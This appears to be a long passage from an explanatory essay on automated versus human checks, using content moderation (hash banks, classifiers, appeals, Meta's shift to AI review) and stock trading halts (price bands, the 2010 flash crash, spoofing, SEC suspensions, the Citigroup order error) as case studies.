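The simplest check compares each upload with a bank of images that people have already judged to break the rules. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the outside panel that can overrule Meta on individual posts, describes how this works on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Software converts each banked image and each upload into a string of data called a hash, then looks for matches. Depending on the bank, a match can delete the post, put a warning screen over it or, if the bank holds harmless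 images, leave it alone. A match shows that two pictures are the same, but not why someone posted the second one.

New material needs a classifier, a program trained on posts that people have labelled. The classifier scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. Typically, software removes posts that score above a high cut-off and queues those with middling scores for human review.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts score above the high cut-off, and 190 of those break the rules. Another 300 have middling scores, and half break the rules. The other 9,500 include 60 that break the rules but that the classifier scored too low. The number of errors then depends on how the middle 300 are handled.

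| Decision on the middle 300 | Good posts removed | Bad posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judge each one, without mistakes | 10 | 60 |
| Software leaves them all up | 10 | 210 |
| Software removes them all | 160 | 60 |

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a person or system has to interpret the posts more accurately or have more information about them.

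Users can also report posts and appeal against removals. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* describe human reviewers working through reported videos around the clock, but reports do not always reach a person. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a user who reported an explicit AI-made image of a woman on Instagram. Meta's system closed the report because 48 hours had passed without a review, regardless of what the image showed, and then automatically closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board took the case. It then added the image to a bank so software could find other copies.

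### One picture, several meanings

A photograph of a bare breast may be pornography, or it may show women how to check for a lump. A video of a teacher hitting a pupil can humiliate the child, but it can also be the evidence that gets the teacher dismissed. The Oversight Board recommended in one of its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* that Meta allow such videos in certain circumstances. Satire is similarly ambiguous because it often repeats the words it mocks.

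Much of the context is in the platform's own data, including the caption, the account's history and the post that a comment answers. A check that looks only at the image misses this context, but a better check could use it. Other facts have to come from outside the platform. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that Facebook typically needs information from a family member before it removes a dead person's account. For some other decisions, it consults local partners or public news sources. These enquiries are moderation's closest equivalent to a caseworker's call to an employer.

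### Spring 2020: the reviewers go home

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home and relied more on software. This is a rare example of large platforms suddenly losing much of their human review. The classifiers were much less capable than today's language models, so their error rates are out of date.

YouTube chose the option in the last row of the table above. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, the company explained that it let software remove more videos, knowing that some videos that broke no rules would be removed too, rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

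| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

Most of these counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The higher figure for first-quarter removals comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled fits only the lower figure.

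Known false flags therefore rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. The real share could be much higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They also had less reason to appeal, since YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. Before the pandemic, YouTube's reviewers had cleared millions of software-flagged videos each quarter. If even a modest share of such videos came down unreviewed in the spring, the 161,000 reinstated videos were only a fraction of those removed by mistake.

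The comparison is imperfect because YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals and changed how it counted them in June 2020, a change recorded in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Still, the success rate of appeals doubled, as one would expect when software removes posts that reviewers used to clear.

At Facebook and Instagram, some removals fell instead. The figures below come from Rosen's posts, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*.

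| Posts acted on, 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

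Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, blamed the first two falls on a shortage of reviewers. Reviewers judge self-harm and child-safety posts and help improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. If no reviewer is there to judge an image, the software may leave up a thousand copies of it, so the number of posts caught automatically can fall because fewer people are reviewing.

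The counts have other explanations too. Hate speech removals more than doubled partly because Facebook had extended its software in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. Lockdown may have changed what people posted. Action on self-harm posts on Facebook itself fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, but it had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers were at work for most of that quarter. Instagram's figures recovered over the summer while review capacity was still below normal, although some reviewers had returned and the software had improved. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records later revisions to some of the 2020 figures.

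The counts also can't be used to tell how many harmful posts stayed up. Facebook said it had concentrated on the worst material, so the posts it missed may have been less serious on average. The number of posts it flagged wrongly is even harder to estimate, because it offered almost no appeals that spring. It did restore 533,000 posts without an appeal after removing them under its terrorism rules.

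### A cartoon in the image bank

People also caused one of the best-documented errors in automated moderation. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, based on the national police crest, of three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta translated the caption as "Baton and Kick". Facebook deleted the post sixteen months later, when three people had seen it and nobody had reported it.

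A reviewer had mistakenly put the same cartoon in a bank of images connected with criminal organisations, and software was removing every copy it found. Meta told the Oversight Board how many copies it had removed but did not let the Board publish the number. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) won. Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the image in the bank, so the software kept removing others. This user's appeal failed because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, against inciting violence. After the Board took the case, Meta found that the cartoon broke neither rule, took it out of the bank and reversed all the remaining removals.

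All 215 appeals concerned the same image, so they also give a rough measure of how consistently reviewers judged it. About 2.3% of the decisions were wrong. Meta said that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. If each had a 2.3% chance of error and judged independently, both would be wrong about once in 1,850 harmless images. That is a good safeguard for a single post, but a large platform could still bank harmless images regularly, and each one could cause thousands of posts to be removed.

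The hash could not show that the cartoon criticised police violence, so somebody had to look at it and understand it. Once reviewers had overturned enough removals, a simple count of those reversals was enough to show that something was wrong with the bank entry. Meta's software made that count and alerted the company's engineers around the time this user's post came down, but a month later nobody had acted on the alert.

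Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes a remedy, an "appeals circuit breaker", that more of the company's teams would adopt. It pauses matches for an image after a small number of successful appeals, until someone can review the image again. This lets a few overrides correct the rule as well as the individual posts. It works only if affected users appeal and reviewers judge the appeals properly.

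The Board also asked Meta to publish its banks' error rate for each policy. Meta refused, arguing that the figures could confuse people without the context of its other checks. CDT, an American digital-rights group, had already told the Board in a comment on the case that Meta published little about the bank (CDT, 2022).

### Spelling around the filter

Users can get past a text filter by changing a word in a way that people still recognise. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same, but computers store them as different characters. A filter that searches for the exact spelling of a slur will miss a version with one Cyrillic letter. In Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*, Thomas Hughes, who runs a body that hears appeals against platforms, described users mixing alphabets and replacing slurs with symbols.

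A programmer can catch words disguised with lookalike letters by converting those letters to a single form before the search. Substitute words are harder to handle. Many people write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide" because they expect a filter to catch the usual words. Some are encouraging self-harm, while others are grieving or asking for help. If a platform bans "unalive", it will block posts from both groups, and the people encouraging self-harm will invent another word.

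People targeted by a new code, and others who speak the same slang, are well placed to notice it first. A reviewer who doesn't know the code may pass the post, as the software did. Local groups can catch some of the posts that reviewers miss. In Slovakia, the association digiQ has collected posts that attack Roma people, migrants and others but that platforms left up. Nearly all of them are in Slovak.

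How fast a platform can respond to new coded language depends on the type of check. It can change a word list in minutes. A classifier usually needs new labelled examples and another round of training, so someone must first notice the coded language and find enough posts that use it. A large language model may work out the meaning from the rest of the conversation, or follow a new instruction that explains it. Meta says its newer systems handle changing code words and emoji, and its teams can adjust those systems quickly, but its description gives no times.

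### Appeals in Europe

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. Hughes runs one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), its staff examined the content in 2,907 cases from April 2025 to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

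| What the user contested | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | 63% |
| A post the platform removed | 52% |
| A suspended account | 35% |

The 59% is not the platforms' error rate, because users choose which decisions to contest, as patients do with medical denials. Campaign groups also sent in large batches of posts that they believed broke the rules. Almost half of the cases the centre examined concerned reported hate speech that a platform had left up. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those, and excluding these cases lowers the overall figure from 59% to 48%. Platforms also affected the sample by supplying the content in some cases and not others.

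The centre issued another 7,378 "default" decisions in users' favour because the platform had not provided the content. Most were about suspended accounts. Adding them to the 1,714 reviewed cases that users won would give a success rate of 88%, but nobody at the centre had judged the content in the default cases.

The 2,907 reviewed cases are more useful for showing where platforms have trouble. The centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of disputes from digiQ, which suggests a weakness with hate speech in Slovak, even though digiQ chose the posts. For misinformation left up, the centre disagreed in only 31% of cases. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, another group submitted Instagram comments, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The centre decided against Meta in all 20 it had reviewed. The word "monkey" is harmless under a photograph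 from a zoo, so a check needs to include the picture above the comment.

The results don't separate software's mistakes from human moderators' mistakes, and some of these may be reasonable disagreements about a vague rule. The centre's decisions are not binding. It had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts reported by digiQ and two similar groups, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

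### Threats against a journalist

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board's first ruling on a permanent account ban, shows that people can miss a threat as well as find one. The case concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta left them up, although it had quickly removed two other posts, one with a listed anti-gay slur and one with a sexual image.

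The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who passed the matter to an internal team. The team removed a post that used a sexual insult against her, but it too missed the two death threats. Meta identified the threats and banned the account only after a second complaint. The Board attributed the delay partly to a possible lack of clear guidance for reviewers, and pointed out that someone without contacts at the company would have had no recourse.

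The Board upheld the ban but was concerned about how Meta treats users who lose their accounts. It received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who did not understand why they had been banned or thought the ban was wrong. Some reported that Meta had refused their appeals within moments. We can't tell from these complaints how many bans are mistaken, but the Board's objection to these appeals does not depend on that number, because there is no reason to expect a different result from an appeal that runs the same automated process on the same inputs.

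The Board advised letting users explain themselves in writing and giving priority to human review in borderline cases. A written explanation adds information whether a person or a language model reads it. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these as principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

### Language models take over the queue

Platforms are now replacing many of the reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation firms. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline applies the 90% to staff, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), summarising the Financial Times,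 reported that human review might fall by more than 90% for certain types of content. People still usually handled appeals, and the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

TikTok is also shifting moderation work from people to AI. AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025) reported that several hundred British jobs were at risk. Daily Observer's *TikTok to axe most human moderators, AI takes larger role* (July 2026) described plans to cut hundreds more in places including Singapore, Indonesia and Dublin.

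An LLM reviewer can consider a caption, a picture and a web address together, so its work is closer to case review than that of older classifiers. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the example of a fake sporting goods shop. The system detected that the site used a real company's logo but had unusually low prices and a suspicious address. Meta also reports that one AI tool stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which its review teams had caught.

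Meta's most direct comparison of AI with human reviewers concerns posts offering or seeking sex. In early tests, its AI caught more than twice as much prohibited material as the reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. In 2020, YouTube caught more bad videos but also removed more good ones, whereas Meta reports both fewer missed violations and fewer wrongful removals. If that is right, the AI did more than lower the threshold for removing posts.

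Meta's model may still not have judged each post better than a person would. Software can read far more posts than a review team, so it could find twice as many violations just by checking more posts. A fairer test would give the model and the reviewers the same random sample, with the same surrounding posts, and have specialists who speak the language decide the right answers without knowing which decisions were the model's. Solicitation may also be easier to judge than satire or news footage of violence, for which Meta published no comparable results. Meta was also testing its own product while it wanted to cut costs. Its figures are good evidence that models can beat human reviewers at some moderation work, but weaker evidence about the posts whose meaning depends most on context.

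Meta says people will continue to make the most complex decisions, including the final decision on appeals against account bans. Meta would still need random audits to find bad posts that a model passes with high confidence.

Reviewers spend their working days looking at violence and abuse, which is a strong reason to automate even where people and models are equally accurate. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that Meta agreed in a 2020 legal settlement to provide its moderators with counselling. Meta also lets reviewers blur images or remove the colour, although an Australian study has questioned how much this helps. An image bank can spare them more, because once someone has judged a picture, software can remove the copies without anyone seeing it again.

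Language models could reduce this exposure further, but people still have to train and test them. One person who tested safety guardrails for Meta's AI described spending "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

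## Trading halts: why did the price move?

A stock exchange records every order and trade to a tiny fraction of a second, so its automated checks have far better data than a welfare agency's. The data show exactly how far and how fast a price moved, but not why. A company may have lost a lawsuit, a trader may have typed too many zeros, or strangers on social media may have persuaded thousands of people to buy. All three can look the same in the price record, but an exchange would want to let the first move stand, stop the second and investigate the third.

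### Five per cent in five minutes

The main automated check on individual American shares is the limit up-limit down (LULD) rule, which regulators approved in 2012. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), by the committee that runs the plan, describes how it works. Software averages the prices at which a share traded over the previous five minutes to get a reference price. For a large company's shares, it then sets a band 5% above and below that price. If the reference price is $25.00, no trade may take place below $23.75 or above $26.25.

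During heavy selling, the lowest offer may fall to $23.75, the bottom of the band. This starts a "limit state", which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take the shares offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise all trading in the share stops for at least five minutes, and an auction then sets a new price. The same process applies when the highest bid reaches $26.25, the top of the band.

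Most smaller companies' shares have a 10% band, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider ones. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day, so about nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, but it counted the pauses without examining why each price had moved. Some of the pauses presumably interrupted prices that were moving for good reason.

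Because the reference price follows the market, the rule responds more to the speed of a price change than to its size. If a small company's shares rise by a steady 1% a minute, the five-minute average stays about 2.5% behind the latest price. The reference price lags slightly more because it updates only when the average has changed by at least 1%. The share price still stays well inside its 10% band. After an hour, the price is up 82% and the rule has not paused trading.

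### Who else can stop trading

Three other kinds of halt operate alongside the price bands. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in the last row of the table, is the federal markets regulator.

| Halt | What starts it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | One share's quotes stay at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% or 13% in a day | 15 minutes |
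| Market-wide circuit breaker, final level | The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Rest of the day |
| Exchange halt | Officials want a company to publish news or answer questions | Until they are satisfied |
| SEC suspension | The SEC decides that investors need protection | Up to 10 business days |

Rules trigger the price bands and market-wide breakers, while exchange halts and SEC suspensions depend on officials' discretion. The SEC also has emergency powers over the whole market, but Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's guide, notes that the agency must consult the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

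The market-wide circuit breakers fired four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Investors already knew why prices were falling, so a reviewer would have had little to add. Each pause gave them 15 minutes to decide what their shares were worth.

### A pause that no person could have called

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. Much of the early selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. One fund manager was using an algorithm to sell a large number of these contracts. The algorithm sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to the official findings reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

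At the worst moment, 2:45:28, the E-Mini's price fell 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. An automated check then stopped trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), who led CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market, gave this account to a Senate committee.

CME's check was designed to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and trigger another sale. The software calculates whether the waiting stop orders could drive the price beyond a set distance, and if so, it pauses the market before they do. It has no information about why people are selling and doesn't need it to prevent a cascade.

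After the five-second pause, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover, even though the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. This suggests that the market had mainly been short of buyers and that the pause gave them time to return. One event can't rule out that they would have returned anyway, but the price turned at the moment of the pause. An official watching a screen would barely have noticed a half-second fall before it was over. CME Group (2010) later urged other markets to adopt similar pauses.

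Individual shares had no such protection that day. Some traded for a penny and others for $100,000. After the crash, the exchanges decided to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from the pre-crash level, which came to more than 20,000 trades. A buyer who got a share at 59% off kept it.

### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

The official report on the crash, published that October, did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the crash, he had been spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they execute.

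A spoofer might want to buy E-Minis below the current price of 1,100. He places orders to sell 3,000 contracts at prices slightly above that. Other traders see a lot of supply and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys from them, cancels his sell orders, and waits for the price to recover. Sarao used a program that moved his large sell orders whenever the market moved, keeping them close enough to be visible but too far away to trade.

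An anonymous American day trader went through records of the orders placed on 6 May and noticed large sell orders that shifted in step with the price and almost never traded. In 2012 he took his analysis to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. Investigators traced the orders to Sarao, whom British police arrested in April 2015. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016.

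The trader had no inside information about Sarao. The exchange and regulators also had the data showing his orders, so a program that searched for big orders being repeatedly moved and cancelled could have flagged them. Exchanges now run such programs. The case therefore does little to show that only a person could have found the spoofing, but it is good evidence that somebody had to think of looking for it before anyone could write the rule. CME had already questioned Sarao about orders he placed before the market opened, but had not stopped him.

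Price and order data alone could not prove the offence. Spoofing is a crime only if the trader intended to cancel the orders from the start, and honest traders also cancel most of their orders because prices change. Prosecutors had evidence of Sarao's intent in his correspondence with programmers, including a request for a feature that would send his order to the back of the queue whenever it was about to trade.

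The discovery also did not settle why prices crashed. A careful reviewer can find real misconduct near an event without finding its cause. Sarao switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later reconstructed the day's trading and concluded that his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash.

### 1,278 halts in one day

The limit up-limit down rule came out of the 2010 crash. It had its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply around the world. The SEC's staff published a research note on the day's trading, and its counts are the most reliable. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports them:

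| What paused | Number of securities | Number of pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange-traded products | 327 | 1,058 |
| Other securities | not given | 220 |
| Total | | 1,278 |

Exchange-traded products are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange, such as a fund that owns shares in every S&P 500 company. The 327 that paused did so about three times each on average, while 80% never paused. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) reports that 302 out of 1,569 paused, because it covers a slightly narrower category.

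More than half of all the pauses were repeats in the same securities, an SEC official said at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016). Nadig's *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (2015) reports from the SEC's note that 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. The rule was meant to slow a panic, but it mostly interrupted the recovery because it reacts to any fast price change, including a return to a sensible level.

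The rule also failed to stop some of the worst falls. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below their previous close soon after the opening, but the rule paused trading in only one of them. The bands were then twice as wide for the first 15 minutes, and the way the software set the first reference price let the shares move even further. Some fell about 16% in a minute. Exchanges have since stopped doubling the bands at the opening.

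A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than its holdings and sell it when it is more expensive. That morning, they often could not tell what the holdings were worth because many shares had not yet opened and others were paused. Each pause removed a price that traders needed to value other securities. Two funds that both tracked the S&P 500 traded at visibly different prices.

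Gerig and Murphy looked for what distinguished the funds that paused. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds whose waiting orders had fallen most were five times as likely to pause as those whose orders had fallen least. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. These results suggest that people were selling American shares in general, through whatever fund was convenient, rather than reacting to bad news about particular funds. Four measures together perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the model was fitted to that day's outcomes.

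The way trading restarted made the problem worse. On NYSE Arca, where most of these funds were listed, the auction after each pause could set a price only within fixed limits. If there were many more sellers than buyers at those prices, the unmatched orders went straight into normal trading and could push the price to the edge of the band again. While prices were falling, more than 90% of these unmatched orders were market orders, which execute at whatever price is available.

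Some investors had set their own triggers. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, had placed stop orders to sell clients' funds if they fell 15%. The orders triggered as intended, but there were so few buyers that the funds sold at about 30% down. He told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes. By midday most prices were back near their pre-opening levels.

### The breaker that did not fire

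The market-wide breaker arguably should have stopped trading that morning but did not, partly because the New York Stock Exchange was opening some shares by hand. It does this on volatile days so that its staff can look for a price that balances buyers and sellers, while Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500.

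The official index used the latest price from each company's own exchange. If a stock had not yet opened there, the index used Friday's closing price. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the opening pages of the SEC's note, reports that the official index fell only 5.2%, while the same shares were down 8% based on the prices at which they were trading on other exchanges. The trigger for a 15-minute halt was a 7% fall.

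The breaker applied its rule correctly to stale data. A person with both figures could have spotted the fault, but software that used current prices could have done so too, and before the opening was over. It is less clear that a halt would have helped. The largest S&P 500 fund reached its low by 9:35 and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40. A halt might have spared people who sold at the bottom, or it might have delayed the recovery.

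Discretionary case review could not have replaced the 1,278 automatic pauses. In Gerig and Murphy's sample, 78% of the funds that paused had their first pause within 15 minutes of the opening. No exchange has the staff to investigate hundreds of securities in that time, and reviewers would have been missing the same prices as everyone else. The remedies that the New York Stock Exchange described to the SEC's committee were better rules. NYSE Arca widened the limits on its reopening auctions and made pauses lengthen automatically when too many orders were unmatched.

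The bands operate only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The committee that runs the rule said in May that it would also propose bands for the overnight trading that American exchanges planned to begin in December 2026.

### Rushing to beat the halt

A publicly known trigger can change behaviour before it fires. If the market is down 6.5% and trading stops at 7%, an investor who needs to sell this afternoon has a reason to sell now. If enough investors do this, their sales cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

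Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *On Rules versus Discretion in Procedures to Halt Trade* (1995) uses a mathematical model to compare halts set off by a fixed trigger with halts called by officials. With a fixed trigger, traders know exactly when they are about to lose the chance to trade, so they trade earlier and make prices more volatile. They have less reason to do so when they are unsure when a halt will come, because no particular price is the last one at which they can get out. For similar reasons, unpredictable review can deter misconduct.

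The best-known real example comes from China, which introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both levels on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within the first 15 minutes of trading, then reached 7% within a minute or two of the pause ending. The authorities abandoned the breaker that night. Investors may have been rushing to sell before the breaker closed the market, but there was also bad news that week, and prices might have fallen as fast without the rule.

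Studies of many shares can separate these explanations better. Cho, Russell and colleagues, in *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), used minute-by-minute data from Taiwan, where shares could move only a fixed percentage each day. Prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit, even after allowing for existing momentum. The evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit was weak, so the study supports rushed buying better than panic selling.

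American evidence is less conclusive. Tests by the consulting firm Cornerstone, in a document the SEC published on the price bands, found that waiting orders became scarce shortly before a share reached its band. But they became similarly scarce during other large price moves, so traders might have withdrawn because they expected a halt or for other reasons.

Discretion can also drive traders away. The New York Stock Exchange asked market participants why so many firms that normally stand ready to trade had pulled back in August 2015. Some had feared that the market-wide breaker would fire and leave them unable to cover their positions, which fits Subrahmanyam's concern about rules. Others remembered the trades that exchanges had cancelled in 2010 and worried that officials would do it again. A trader who buys during a panic takes a risk for nothing if the purchase is later cancelled. The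 interviews can't show how much each fear mattered, but they suggest that Subrahmanyam's case for unpredictability applies better to the timing of a halt than to the cancellation of trades.

### Up tenfold in three weeks

In September 2025, shares in QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong digital marketing company, rose by nearly 1000% in less than three weeks. The rise followed social media promotion and an announcement about cryptocurrency, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026).

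Price bands could slow a rise like this but not prevent it. Even if QMMM had risen only in 10% jumps, each followed by a five-minute pause, about 25 jumps would have produced the whole rise. The pauses would have totaled about two hours, and after each one trading would have resumed with the same buyers reading the same messages.

The SEC suspended trading for ten business days, from 29 September to 10 October, because of the social media posts those buyers were reading. Its *Trading Suspensions* (2025) notice of 26 September says that "unknown persons" had recommended the shares in those posts, apparently to inflate the price artificially. In such a scheme, known as a pump and dump, the organisers buy first, persuade others to buy so that the price rises, and then sell to them.

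By 22 October, the SEC had suspended trading in nine Asia-based companies, according to Cooley's *SEC Intensifies Oversight of Foreign Companies That Participate in U.S. Capital Markets* (2025). The total had reached 14 when Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Latest SEC Trading Suspensions Should Be a Wake-Up Call for Foreign Issuers* (2026) appeared in early February, and Cooley (2026) still put it at 14 on 27 April. Newsroom America has since listed suspensions of Happy City Holdings in June and TJGC Group in October. Its notices don't give reasons, so it is too early to count these as the fifteenth and sixteenth in the series.

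Human review added a different kind of evidence here. Price and volume can show that a share is rising oddly, but a takeover rumour or a genuine discovery can produce a similar chart. Messages urging strangers to buy, sent by people who hide their identities, make manipulation a much more likely explanation. Software could also collect public messages, and a language model could read far more of them than the SEC's staff could. If the promotion happens in a private chat group, the regulator depends on a member to report it, just as ACFE found that employers often depend on tips.

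A suspension does not prove manipulation. The SEC's notice refers to "potential manipulation" and does not accuse QMMM of anything. Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026) notes that most of the orders attribute the activity to unknown third parties, so a suspended company may look like a suspect when it is a victim. Cooley advises companies in this position, but the point follows from the SEC's own wording.

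The SEC's suspension of QMMM also came after the price had risen. It protected people who had not yet bought. Those who had bought near the top could no longer sell, while the organisers, if there were any, had already had nearly three weeks to sell. Acting earlier would have limited the damage, but the SEC would have had less evidence and a greater risk of halting trading in an honest company.

### From ten days to no end date

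The law limits an SEC suspension to ten business days, but the exchanges have used their own powers to extend these halts. When the first suspensions expired, Nasdaq kept each stock halted until the company had "fully satisfied Nasdaq's request for additional information". By late February 2026 the short halts were becoming indefinite, and Bloomberg Government described companies and shareholders left in limbo.

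A pause triggered by a price band has a known end, so shareholders can trade again in a few minutes even if the pause was a mistake. During a discretionary review, they may wait for months and can't speed up the process, because the exchange is questioning the company.

Appeals offer limited help to suspended companies. In June 2026 the SEC refused a small company's request to end a trading suspension imposed during the pandemic, according to Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court*. Commissioner Hester Peirce agreed with the refusal but argued that companies should be able to go directly to a federal appeals court, without first having to ask the SEC to decide that its own suspension was wrong.

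All 14 suspended companies were foreign. That may be where the schemes were, since promoters favour small, newly listed companies with few shares available to trade. But Cooley notes that the focus on foreign companies fits the Trump administration's "America First" policy, and officials who look for one kind of offender will find more of them. To learn whether the SEC chose well, someone would have to investigate a random sample of shares that rose as fast but that the SEC did not suspend, including American ones.

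### Refusing companies that pass every test

Exchanges can also use discretion before trading starts. To list on Nasdaq, a company must meet numerical standards, such as a minimum share price and a minimum value of shares available to the public. These standards are also triggers, and a promoter can build a company that barely meets them.

In December 2025 Nasdaq won approval to refuse to list a company that meets every numerical standard if Nasdaq believes the shares would be easy to manipulate. It can consider whether the company's auditors, underwriters or other advisers worked on earlier listings that went wrong, and whether American investors would have any legal remedy in the company's home country. An underwriter's history is much harder for a company to change than its own share price, which it can raise to meet a threshold.

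Nasdaq could turn some of this into a rule too, for example by refusing any company whose underwriter has had three clients suspended. Promoters would then switch to a new firm, much as the roofer in the earlier example could bill through a cousin's. An official who recognises the same people behind the new firm can respond at once. This discretion risks guilt by association. Dutch officials treated all the parents who used one childminding agency as suspects, and an exchange could make the same mistake with all the clients of one auditor. A refused company loses access to capital without having broken any rule.

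### Whose interests does a halt serve?

An exchange is also a business that earns fees from both listed companies and traders. Companies may want a halt before bad news or may want to avoid the embarrassment of one, while traders generally want to keep trading. The accounting scholar Sarah Zechman and her co-authors found that exchanges' use of discretion over halts reflects their constituents' preferences.

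An exchange may call better halts if it listens to the company, which often knows best whether an important announcement is coming. But the exchange could also treat two shares with the same news differently because one company or group of traders has more influence. The limit up-limit down rule sets the same price band for every share in the same category and price range.

Discretion at Citigroup caused a different kind of failure on 2 May 2022. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares, but he typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, creating an order worth $444 billion.

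Hard blocks in Citigroup's software, which nobody at the trader's desk could override, stopped $255 billion of the order. For the remaining $189 billion, the software showed a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first few lines were visible. The trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest, and he did. An algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares before he noticed and cancelled the order. Share prices fell briefly across Europe, with the main Swedish index down by as much as 8%. In 2024 British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

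The trader knew what he meant to sell, so in principle he was the right person to judge the software's warnings. But a pop-up that he can dismiss without reading doesn't make him use that knowledge. A hard limit on the order's total value would have worked better, because no one on the desk could have had a good reason to sell $444 billion of shares at once. Regulators criticised Citigroup for not having one. An order of $80 million could be either a mistake or a legitimate trade, so the sensible control would be to have a colleague ask the trader what he is trying to do.

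## When human review catches little

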